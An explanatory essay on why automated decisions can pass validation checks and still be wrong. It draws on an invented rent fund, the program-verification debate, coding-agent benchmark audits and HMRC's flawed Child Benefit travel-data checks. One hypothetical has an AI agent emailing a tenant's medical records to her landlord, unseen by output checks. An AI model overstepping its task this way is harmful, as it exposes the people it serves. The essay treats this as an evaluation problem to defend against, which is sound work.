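# Evaluating automated decisions beyond validation checks

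## Automated decisions and the checks they pass

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions, such as who gets a benefit, which patient a nurse sees first, or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Governments, hospitals, schools, courts and lenders use these systems and normally test them first. The tests range from checking that a date of birth is a real date to running a statistical trial on thousands of old cases. A decision can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, unfair, unwise or harmful, because each test makes only a limited comparison and some parts of the process usually aren't tested at all.

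The simplest systems apply rules that people set beforehand, and apply them the same way every time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, gives the example of software that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation.

A predictive model is built from past cases. A hospital's sepsis model, for example, uses a patient's records to compute a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and the system pages a nurse if the score is high. A statistical procedure, rather than a person, decided how much weight a fast pulse should carry, by finding the weights that best fitted earlier patients. Some models predict an event, such as whether a borrower will repay. Others copy human judgement. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses essay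 grading as its example of this second kind. An essay grader counts as accurate if its marks agree with those of the teachers it learned from, who may have marked badly.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that chooses each step as it works and acts through tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payment service. An agent in a housing office might read a lease, look up the tenant's record, email the landlord for a missing figure and then submit a payment. Unlike a rule or a model, which produces one output per case, an agent takes a series of actions, and some of them affect people before there is a final decision. In this example, the landlord has already learned from the email that his tenant is asking for help.

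When a person signs off on the result, it is less clear that the software decided anything, and rules differ on whether they cover such cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers partial automation, even a summary that an officer reads before deciding. In Australia, guidance from the national privacy regulator, the OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, covers programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. According to the law firm Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), the regulator includes rule-based software, machine learning and generative AI, and lists access to housing assistance among its examples. California's rules are narrower and apply to technology that replaces or substantially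 replaces human decision-making. According to *Reminder* (2026), a note from the law firm Taft, human reviewers count only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The Canadian guide also excludes software that only applies plain criteria from a statute, such as a minimum age of 18, on the ground that it replaces no judgement. This exclusion makes sense for deciding who must file paperwork but less sense for evaluating decisions, because a person whom the software wrongly turns away loses the benefit whether or not it replaced anyone's judgement. Plain rules therefore count as automated decisions here, as does a score that a caseworker almost always follows.

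### From the world to an outcome

Several steps lie between a person's situation and what eventually happens to them:

world → recorded data → rule or prediction → decision → action → outcome

Software works only from what somebody recorded, and the record can leave out what matters to the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for state-provided caregivers that included a field for foot problems. The assessor entered that the person had none, because the person was an amputee. In other cases the record holds a proxy, which is a quantity used in place of the one we want to know. For instance, police databases record arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest.

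Next comes the rule or model that turns the case into a decision. Together with the aim it is meant to serve, this is the policy. For predictive systems, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the step out in symbols. Let X be the recorded data about a person and Y the outcome of interest, such as dropping out of school. The model computes a score

R(X) = E[Y | X],

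which is the average outcome among people whose records look like X. If Y is a yes-or-no event, the score is a probability. The organisation then usually turns the score into a label by setting a threshold t:

Ŷ = 1 if R(X) > t, and 0 otherwise.

Someone chose the threshold t = 0.30, under which a student with a score of 0.31 counts as "at risk" and a student with 0.29 does not. This label is not yet a decision, because the school must still choose whether to give at-risk students extra advising hours, closer attendance monitoring or nothing.

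Someone then has to carry out the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that randomised which caseworkers had access to a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so even good ones could have changed very little. The outcome, last in the chain, is what happens to the people affected after someone acts on the decision.

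Most checks cover the middle of this chain, which consists of the recorded data, the rule or prediction, and the decision. These are easy to test because they exist inside a computer. An agent's actions can also be checked, because they are calls to other software. The two ends of the chain are harder to test, because someone has to go and look to find out whether a record matches the world, and outcomes may take months or years to appear. Individual studies also typically cover only some of the steps. On the risk scores that US courts use before trial, Raji and colleagues find that benchmark studies cover the data, the score and the outcome, while laboratory studies of human behaviour cover the score, the label and the decision.

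### A city rent fund

A single invented case makes the checks easier to compare. A city gives one-off grants to tenants who are behind on their rent, aiming to keep them in their homes. An application qualifies if the applicant's identity matches the city's register, household income is under $3,000 a month, and documents show rent arrears. No grant may exceed $2,000, and the year's grants may not exceed $1 million in total, which is enough for 500 grants of $2,000.

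Write mᵢ for the monthly income on application i, aᵢ for the documented arrears and gᵢ for the grant. For every application that receives money, the identity must match and

mᵢ < 3,000, aᵢ > 0, gᵢ ≤ 2,000,

and for the fund as a whole

Σ gᵢ ≤ 1,000,000.

These conditions are the fund's specification, the written or coded requirements for the system's outputs. An option that meets all of them is feasible. There are a great many feasible ways to spend the million, and the specification doesn't determine who gets the money if 900 tenants qualify.

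The city could run the fund with any of the three kinds of software. A fixed rule could pay qualifying tenants in order of arrival until the money runs out. A predictive model could estimate each tenant's risk of eviction within six months, and the city could pay the tenants with the highest scores first. An agent could handle each file from its arrival in the inbox through the bank transfer. All three versions would have the same specification.

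### What each check compares

A deterministic check always returns the same result on the same data. For example, a check against the $2,000 cap will pass a $1,700 grant every time it runs. Many common checks are deterministic.

| Check | Compares | With | In the rent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range check | one recorded value | a permitted form or range | income is a number and not negative |
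| Business rule | the recorded facts of a case | criteria from law or policy | income is under $3,000 |
| Constraint check | one decision, or all of them together | a limit | the grant is within the cap, the total within the budget |
| Regression test | the outputs of a new software version | expected outputs for stored cases | test applications still get the right grants after an update |
| Policy filter | an action that an agent proposes | a list of permissions | the agent may pay only the landlord's registered account |
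| Held-out accuracy | a model's predictions | recorded outcomes of past cases | predicted evictions match court records |

Format and range checks mostly catch typing errors, which is the purpose the Commonwealth Ombudsman gives for them, but they catch only some of these errors. If a tenant types an income of $2,400 as $24,000, a sensible upper limit will stop it, but $2,040 would pass both checks.

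Business rules need two separate comparisons, one with the law and one with the code that implements them. For the first, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to tag every rule with the section of the Act it came from, so that anyone can compare the two. For the second, the Ombudsman's guide recommends test cases, with the agency's policy staff taking part, because the code may implement even a published rule wrongly or mishandle its interaction with another. In the rent fund, staff might work out by hand that an income of $2,999 qualifies and one of $3,000 does not, then run both through the software.

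Regression tests, which are unrelated to statistical regression, check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to test again after every modification, and to keep old versions of the rules where backdated decisions may need them. Suppose the city raises the income limit from $3,000 to $3,200 in January. A late decision on a December application may still have to use the old limit, so the stored test cases need to include both.

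The "policy" in a policy filter is a security term for what a program may and may not do, not the policy that turns a case into a decision. The filter sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes to pay $1,700 into a certain account, the filter checks the amount and the account against the agent's permissions, then allows or blocks the call. This check is deterministic if the permissions are fixed. Some filters use a second language model to judge the action, so the same action may pass on one run and fail on the next. The filter also needs to keep a running total, because if it looked at one call at a time it would allow two payments of $1,500 to the same tenant, since each is under the cap even if their sum is not.

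Held-out accuracy differs from the other checks because no rule determines the right answer for each case. The developer sets aside some past cases with known outcomes, fits the model to the others, and compares its predictions for the set-aside cases with what happened. A common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. What counts as a pass depends on who sets the threshold.

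The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital tool, came with an AUC of over 0.80, but in an external validation it failed to identify 67% of the patients with sepsis, Raji and colleagues report. It also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to Liu and colleagues. The AUC and the missed cases do not strictly contradict each other, because an AUC describes the ranking across every possible threshold, while the share of missed patients depends on the one threshold in use. But a hospital that bought the tool because of its AUC would not have known how many patients it was going to miss. Liu and colleagues add that developers usually build a model on a different population from the one it is used on, so a vendor's figures may not apply there even when they are correct.

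### Verification, validation and model validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for its purpose.

The rent fund's specification allows a $2,000 grant to a tenant who owes $300, a flaw that shows the difference between verification and validation. Software that pays the $2,000 passes verification because the specification doesn't forbid it, and the programmers have made no mistake. Validation should catch the problem when someone from the housing office tries the system on realistic applications and notices the payment. The city would then add a condition that no grant may exceed the documented arrears.

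Usage is less consistent than this in practice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses "verification" for checking business rules against legislation as well as for checking code against rules. People who work with automated decisions often use "validation" to mean testing against criteria fixed in advance, which is narrower than testing fitness for purpose. In this narrower sense, output validation tests a single decision, such as whether a grant is under the cap, and model validation tests predictions on past cases. A model could rank tenants by eviction risk almost perfectly, and so pass model validation, while the city gives its money to tenants who would be evicted even with $2,000.

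### What a pass can leave open

Suppose a tenant earns $2,600 a month and owes $1,700. Her identity matches, her documents are in order, and the system pays her $1,700. Every check passes, including the new one on arrears, but five questions may still be unanswered.

- Are the inputs complete? The form has no field for a court date, and her eviction hearing is on Thursday.
- Is the rule right? An income limit of $3,000 per household treats a single tenant and a family of five alike.
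- Is the treatment fair? Tenants who rent without a written lease may owe just as much and have no papers to prove it.
- Was this the best permitted option? The same $1,700 could have cleared the debts of two other qualifying tenants, and the specification allows that just as readily.
- Did it help? She may keep her home because of the grant. She may also lose it a month later, or she may have been about to borrow the money from her sister, in which case she would have kept it anyway.

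## What a passed check establishes

The rent fund's software paid $1,700 to a tenant who owed $1,700, and the payment passed every check. It is tempting to conclude that the payment was correct, but that conclusion also needs four premises:

- The check runs as written. The code really does compare the grant with the cap.
- The check captures the specification. The cap applies to each tenant, so the check has to add up all of a tenant's payments.
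- The specification captures what the city wants, which is to keep tenants in their homes.
- The data describe the world. The tenant does earn $2,600 a month and does owe $1,700.

A tester can fairly easily find out whether a check runs as written by feeding it a grant of $2,001 and seeing what happens. Some doubt remains even after a mathematical proof that the code is right. John McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) lists the ways a proved program can still fail. The machine may break down, its manual may misdescribe it, or there may be a mistake in the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions or in the software that checked the proof. The last item is that the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

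Checking whether the check captures the specification requires comparing the two. Software can do much of this if both are in a formal language. If the specification is a paragraph of law, a person has to read it, and worked test cases will reveal only the misreadings that affect those cases.

A check written from the specification can't show that the specification is what the city wants, because any gap in the specification is also in the check. This is why the fund could pay $2,000 to a tenant who owed $300 until the city added a condition on arrears. McCarthy suggests redundant specifications, which state the same requirement in more than one way, so that a gap in one version may show up as a conflict with another.

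A check can compare one record with another, such as the income on a tenant's form with the income on her tax return. Agreement makes a typing error less likely, but both figures could be out of date if she lost her job last week.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general point as a formula. They are concerned with test scores for machine learning models, but the logic is the same for a single check:

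M ∧ A → I.

Here M is the measurement, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and A is the set of extra assumptions that connect them. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If the city knew only that the check worked and that the grant had passed it, it could claim only that the grant was within the limits according to the figures in the file.

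### Smith on programs, models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this case. He thought that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

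He argues that designers begin with a model of the part of the world their program will deal with, and that a model has to leave most things out. They then write a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which sets out how to achieve it. Both use the terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, but it doesn't show how well the model matches the world. At Thule, the designers hadn't predicted reflections from the moon, so a specification based on their model would probably have left them out too, and the program could have satisfied it perfectly.

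Smith also gives the example of someone who writes a program to factor numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. With that condition added, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

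Smith uses the example of ordering a refrigerator to argue that longer specifications don't solve this. The contract can fix the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but the buyer also expects that the refrigerator won't weigh a ton or fling objects across the kitchen when the door opens. People fill in such requirements by common sense, while a program has only what its designers put into it. Simulation doesn't help much either, because the simulator also relies on a model.

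The rent fund's model of a household consists of an identity, an income and a debt. A proof that the software never breaks the fund's conditions would cover every possible combination of these entries, but nothing else about the tenant. Smith acknowledges that people have the same problem, since they also reason from partial models. But the people who doubted the Thule alarm knew something that the program could not represent, and a caseworker may have the same advantage.

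### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave only from experience. A proof therefore can't guarantee what the program will do when it runs. Fetzer's argument casts doubt on the premise that the check runs as written, whereas Smith's mostly casts doubt on the premises about the specification and the data.

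In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise quotes Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deductive reasoning. A reader later pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment", which make Hoare's claim more modest.

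The charge that Fetzer attacks a straw man still seems only partly fair. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification by arguing that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing completely. McCarthy, who also defended verification, described its goal as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases, which is rather close to that position.

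Barwise's own reply is better. He treats program verification as applied mathematics. An astronomer who calculates an orbit also proves things about a model and relies on evidence that the model fits the planet. Engineers have unusually good models of computers because they built the computers. On this view, the gap Fetzer found is real but small, and is no reason to stop proving things about programs. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which leaves little of the original dispute.

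Barwise separates program correctness, where the program computes the intended algorithm, from computer system correctness, where the machine does its intended job in the world. Proving the second would also require a reliable model of the users and the environment, which he considers far harder to build than a model of a computer.

McCarthy makes a similar distinction using an imaginary program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, so a proof can settle it. Another might require the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots following instructions. Proving this requires a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. For the rent fund, "no grant exceeds the arrears" is the first kind of specification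 and "the tenant keeps her home" is the second.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) gives a very short refutation of Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but it also shows how little a proof can establish. If the fund required only that each grant be either above $2,000 or not, every payment would pass.

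The two camps' views ended up closer than they seemed during the quarrel. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is nearly Smith's wording. The blogger egdaylight quotes the column.

### How much a pass changes the odds

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. A check stops 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly stops 2% of the right ones.

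| | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Passed | 882 | 40 | 922 |

Of the 922 decisions that pass, 882 are right, or 95.7%, up from 90%. In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong beforehand, s the share of wrong decisions that the check stops, and f the share of right decisions that it stops, then

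P(right | passed) = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − s)].

Now suppose all 100 errors come from a mistaken rule that the check also uses. Perhaps the council raised the income limit to $3,200, but the payment software and the check both still use $3,000. The check then stops none of these errors. It still stops 18 right decisions for unrelated reasons, such as a surname with an apostrophe. Of the 982 decisions that pass, 882 are right, which is 89.8%, slightly below the 90% that are right without a check. A pass is evidence of a right decision only if s is larger than f.

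Adding more checks helps if they make different mistakes. A second check with the same rates but independent mistakes would raise the 95.7% to 98.2%. Running the same deterministic check twice would change nothing. Most real cases fall between these, and it can be hard to tell where. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) warn in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that several indicators may agree only because they share an institutional bias.

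### How a tester knows the right answer

To fill in the table above, the city would have to know which 100 decisions were wrong. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem.

A clerk with a calculator is a good enough oracle, or source of expected results, for the amount of a grant. Other oracles are weaker. Stored outputs from an older version of the software preserve that version's mistakes. A second, independently written program can reveal slips in the first, but two teams that read the same ambiguous sentence may misread it in the same way.

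Testers can also check whether a system's answers relate to each other as they should. If a tenant's debt rises by $100 and nothing else changes, the grant shouldn't fall. Testers can spot a failure without knowing the correct grant, but a system that paid everyone nothing would pass this test.

For questions of quality or judgement, the usual oracle is an expert, and experts disagree. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It took 47 human-written code changes that open-source projects had already accepted and gave them to current maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, without telling them who or what had written the code. The maintainers accepted only 68%. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual tools, but an oracle that rejects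 about a third of previously accepted work is clearly noisy.

### Evidence from coding agents

METR ran its study mainly to compare automatic tests with expert judgement on work by AI agents. Coding suits this comparison because a computer can grade answers in bulk and a programmer can review the same answers by hand.

The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a change to fix it. The agent never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, and most of these changes had passed the tests. Because the maintainers were also strict with human work, METR divided their acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

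Even after this adjustment, scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these changes failed to fix the fault and others broke code elsewhere in the project, but maintainers also rejected changes for poor style, so a rejection doesn't always mean the fault remained. How well the tests performed therefore depends on whether a pass was meant to show that the fault was fixed or that the change was ready to use.

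METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same set, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution with a different function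 name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. METR found far fewer faults of this kind. It had maintainers look at failed changes for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work in only one. Both results can be right, because OpenAI looked where faulty tests were most likely and METR's sample was tiny.

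*Separating signal from noise*, another OpenAI article, gives a plausible reason for the faults in these tests. Programmers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not as a general standard for every possible solution. The same thing can happen in an office when staff base test cases on how the old system worked.

A pass can be misleading even when the test is fine. OpenAI found that the leading models it examined, including its own, could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so the models had seen that material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing conclusions from a score requires, among other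 conditions, that the model be independent of the test data, and these models did not meet that condition.

A check on the final result may also miss what a tool-using agent did to get there. Suppose the rent fund's agent pays the right amount to the right landlord, but first emails him the tenant's medical records to explain why she fell behind. A check that compares the final payment record with the expected one will still pass. The changes in METR's study that fixed one thing and broke another are a milder version of this problem, because the damage stayed in the code, where a reviewer could find it. To stop the email, the city would need a policy filter that covers emails as well as payments. If the agent is allowed to email landlords, someone must also check what the emails contain.

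### From code to decisions about people

The percentages from these studies don't apply to welfare or health care. Writing a change to a large software program is an open-ended task, and a fixed rule that calculates a grant may well make fewer mistakes. But the tests went wrong because someone wrote them for a narrow purpose and others later treated a pass as a sign of something broader, which can also happen in these fields.

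In some respects, a code change is easier to evaluate than a grant. A maintainer can read the whole change, run it, and undo it if it causes trouble. A caseworker reviewing a grant sees only the file and can't test whether the money will help the tenant over the next six months. An eviction is also much harder to undo than a faulty line of code.

Mukundan and colleagues add that decisions about people often involve several conclusions, each needing its own support. They describe an employer whose model predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer reads a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Testing the model on past employees can show only that its predictions are accurate. People also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so accuracy doesn't show that the model measures diligence. Even if it did, the employer would still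 have to explain why a low prediction justifies rejection.

### What checks can rule out

Checks are still worth using. A check on the cap takes almost no effort to run on all 500 grants, gives the same answer every time, and is easy to explain. If a caseworker tells an applicant that her income is $3,050 and the limit is $3,000, the applicant can reply that the figure is wrong, which is much easier than disputing a risk score of 0.29.

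Some checks can also exclude a whole class of errors, which testing on examples rarely does. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A test drive would never reveal that fault, whereas a proof covers every input within its assumptions. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose functions have all been formally verified. Its developers still test its speed, the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and whether its functions do what people intended. Paulson thinks the evidence suggests that bugs don't turn up in the verified code itself.

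Smith accepts that trying to construct a proof exposes many simple bugs, because it forces people to spell out the model they had in mind. The city would get some of this benefit just from having to write down what counts as income.

The rent fund can enforce its cap with something much simpler than seL4. If every payment has to go through one short piece of code that refuses anything that would take a tenant's total over $2,000, and that code runs as written, then no tenant can receive more than the cap according to the fund's own records. The check stops 100% of errors of this kind, whether a fixed rule, a predictive model or an agent proposed the payment. The city can block a $20,000 grant without working out why the agent proposed it.

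## Whether the inputs are complete

The rent fund's cap applies only to payments in the fund's own records. If a charity cleared a tenant's rent debt last week, the software will pay her landlord again without breaking any condition. Every figure in her file was correct when she applied, but the file doesn't include the charity's payment.

The inputs to a decision are complete when no obtainable fact outside them would change the decision. The standard is limited to obtainable facts so that it can be met. The city can phone the landlord to ask whether the tenant still owes the debt, but it can't find out whether she will lose her job next March. Completeness also depends on the decision. Identity, income and arrears may be enough to decide whether a tenant qualifies, but to decide which of 900 qualifying tenants to pay first, the city would also want to know who has a court date.

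A rule that ignores court dates gives the same answer whatever the date is, so under this definition its inputs always count as complete if they are judged by the rule's own answers. The comparison therefore has to be with the decision of someone who knows the extra fact and shares the policy's aim.

### Four kinds of gap

- A missing value is an empty field, such as an application with no income on it.
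- A missing source is a whole body of facts that the system never consults, such as the court's list of eviction hearings.
- A stale record used to be right. The tenant earned $3,400 in January and lost her job in February.
- A record of something else is accurate, but about a different fact. A $900 bank deposit may be a loan from the tenant's sister, not income.

A format check will find an empty field, and software can often catch a stale record if the record has a date and the city sets an age limit, such as 60 days. These checks won't detect a missing source or show whether a deposit is a loan or a wage. Mukundan and colleagues point out that making records more accurate doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing or cover only some of the people. The main fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was its rule, but the scheme also had this problem because it used yearly income figures as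 evidence of fortnightly earnings.

### When no record means no event

Software often treats the absence of a record as proof that nothing happened. Database specialists call this the closed-world assumption. It works well when the record itself creates the fact. For example, if a theatre's booking system has no ticket for seat 14, then nobody has bought seat 14. But when events can happen without anyone recording them, a missing record means only that the answer is unknown.

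A check on the available data can't reveal that a source is missing. For example, two people might fly from Belfast to Spain. One settles there, and the other flies back to Dublin and drives home across the Irish border. A database of flights to and from UK airports would show one departure and no return for each, so a deterministic check on it must either flag both people or clear both. Ten more years of UK flight records wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't include the drive from Dublin. Mukundan and colleagues make the general argument that if two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind can't decide between them.

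### Child Benefit and the flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, had this problem with Child Benefit, which it pays to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it often doesn't know when someone has moved abroad. HMRC tried to find these people using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

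In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who, according to airline data, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff then looked for these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which UK employers deduct tax, and dropped the 12% who still seemed to have a UK job. After a few other exclusions, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries, suspending each payment as it did so, and found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

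The wider rollout began in August 2025 with a different process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the PAYE check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. So it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the family had already lost its payments. The period of travel under examination also grew unintentionally from the previous 12 months to five years. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments in all of them.

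HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated these decisions, since staff suspended each payment by hand. But apart from a few exclusions, such as civil servants posted abroad, a match was enough to open an enquiry and suspend payment, so the matching largely determined whose payments stopped.

The flight data had several gaps. The data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so it showed who planned to travel. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* mentions a woman who never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she should have been flying to Portugal. The data also left out ferries and the Channel Tunnel, so anyone who flew to France and took the train home seemed never to have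 come back. The five-year period added old absences, some from before the child was born.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. The final count there was 744 eligible claimants out of 826, or 90%, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that an HMRC director suggested the pilot had missed the problem because it probably included only 140 cases from Northern Ireland. This explanation is only partly convincing, because 140 cases are enough to reveal an error rate anywhere near 90% if someone looks at them separately. However, the PAYE check may have hidden the problem by removing many of these people early.

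HMRC knew the data were weak because the Home Office had told it that travel records alone could not establish where someone lived. HMRC could also use the pilot to estimate how many people moving the PAYE check would affect, since 12% of 23,794 is about 2,900.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The pilot's 61% leaves out everyone the PAYE check had already cleared, so it isn't comparable with figures from the rollout. The National Audit Office put both on the same basis by counting every match that HMRC investigated, as of April 2026.

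| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the PAYE check can't by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people it cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents once the problems emerged, and to a more lenient second version of the PAYE check. If so, some of those cleared may not have been entitled to the money. The longer period probably contributed too, since an absence four years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives today. Moving the check did change who went without money in the meantime. The 527 people in the pilot never lost a payment, while the 5,327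 in the rollout did.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts of eligible claimants range from about 8,000 to 17,000. The National Audit Office's press release gives "over 8000", which appears to be the 8,829 in the table. Adding the 5,327 claimants whom the PAYE check cleared makes 14,156, which is the 59% given in the notes to the same release.

The older figure of 17,000 dates from January 2026, when HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 people by the end of December. HMRC corrected this in March. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of its letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), the earlier figures included cases that HMRC had screened but never opened. Marks now gives 12,800 for December, about 4,200 fewer. The count for the end of November fell by almost the same amount, to 10,800 from the 14,994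 that Tomlinson (2025), a Treasury minister, gave Parliament in *Child Benefit*. This would fit HMRC having counted a single batch of cases by mistake.

| Count | As of | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 17,048 | end of December 2025 | people with payments resumed, before HMRC's correction |
| 12,800 | end of December 2025 | people confirmed eligible, after the correction |
| 8,829 | April 2026 | people confirmed eligible, without those the PAYE check cleared |
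| 14,156 | April 2026 | both groups together |
| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | both groups, with later reconsiderations |

The best current estimate is therefore about 14,400 families, or 61%. Anyone who judged the scheme in December would also have badly underestimated the ineligible share, which was 8% of closed cases then but 41% by February. Eligible families answer quickly because they want their money back, while people who have moved abroad may not answer at all.

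HMRC's current count of 9,300 ineligible people is also uncertain. HMRC ends a claim if the person doesn't reply, so the only evidence against some of them may be a flight record and an unanswered letter, which is the closed-world assumption again. In the pilot, claimants later overturned around 14% of the ineligibility decisions on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC also didn't investigate the families that the data didn't flag, so its records have selective labels and can't show how many emigrants it missed.

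### HMRC's defence and its repairs

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had hoped for £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, and Marks now expects the total to fall below the £350 million in the 2024 budget. HMRC also says that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. The compensation figure is weak evidence that little harm occurred, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be paid.

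HMRC's better argument is that the alternative would be to ask all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, whereas the 23,794 enquiries affected about 0.3% of families. That is a good reason to use travel data to decide whom to ask, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before asking.

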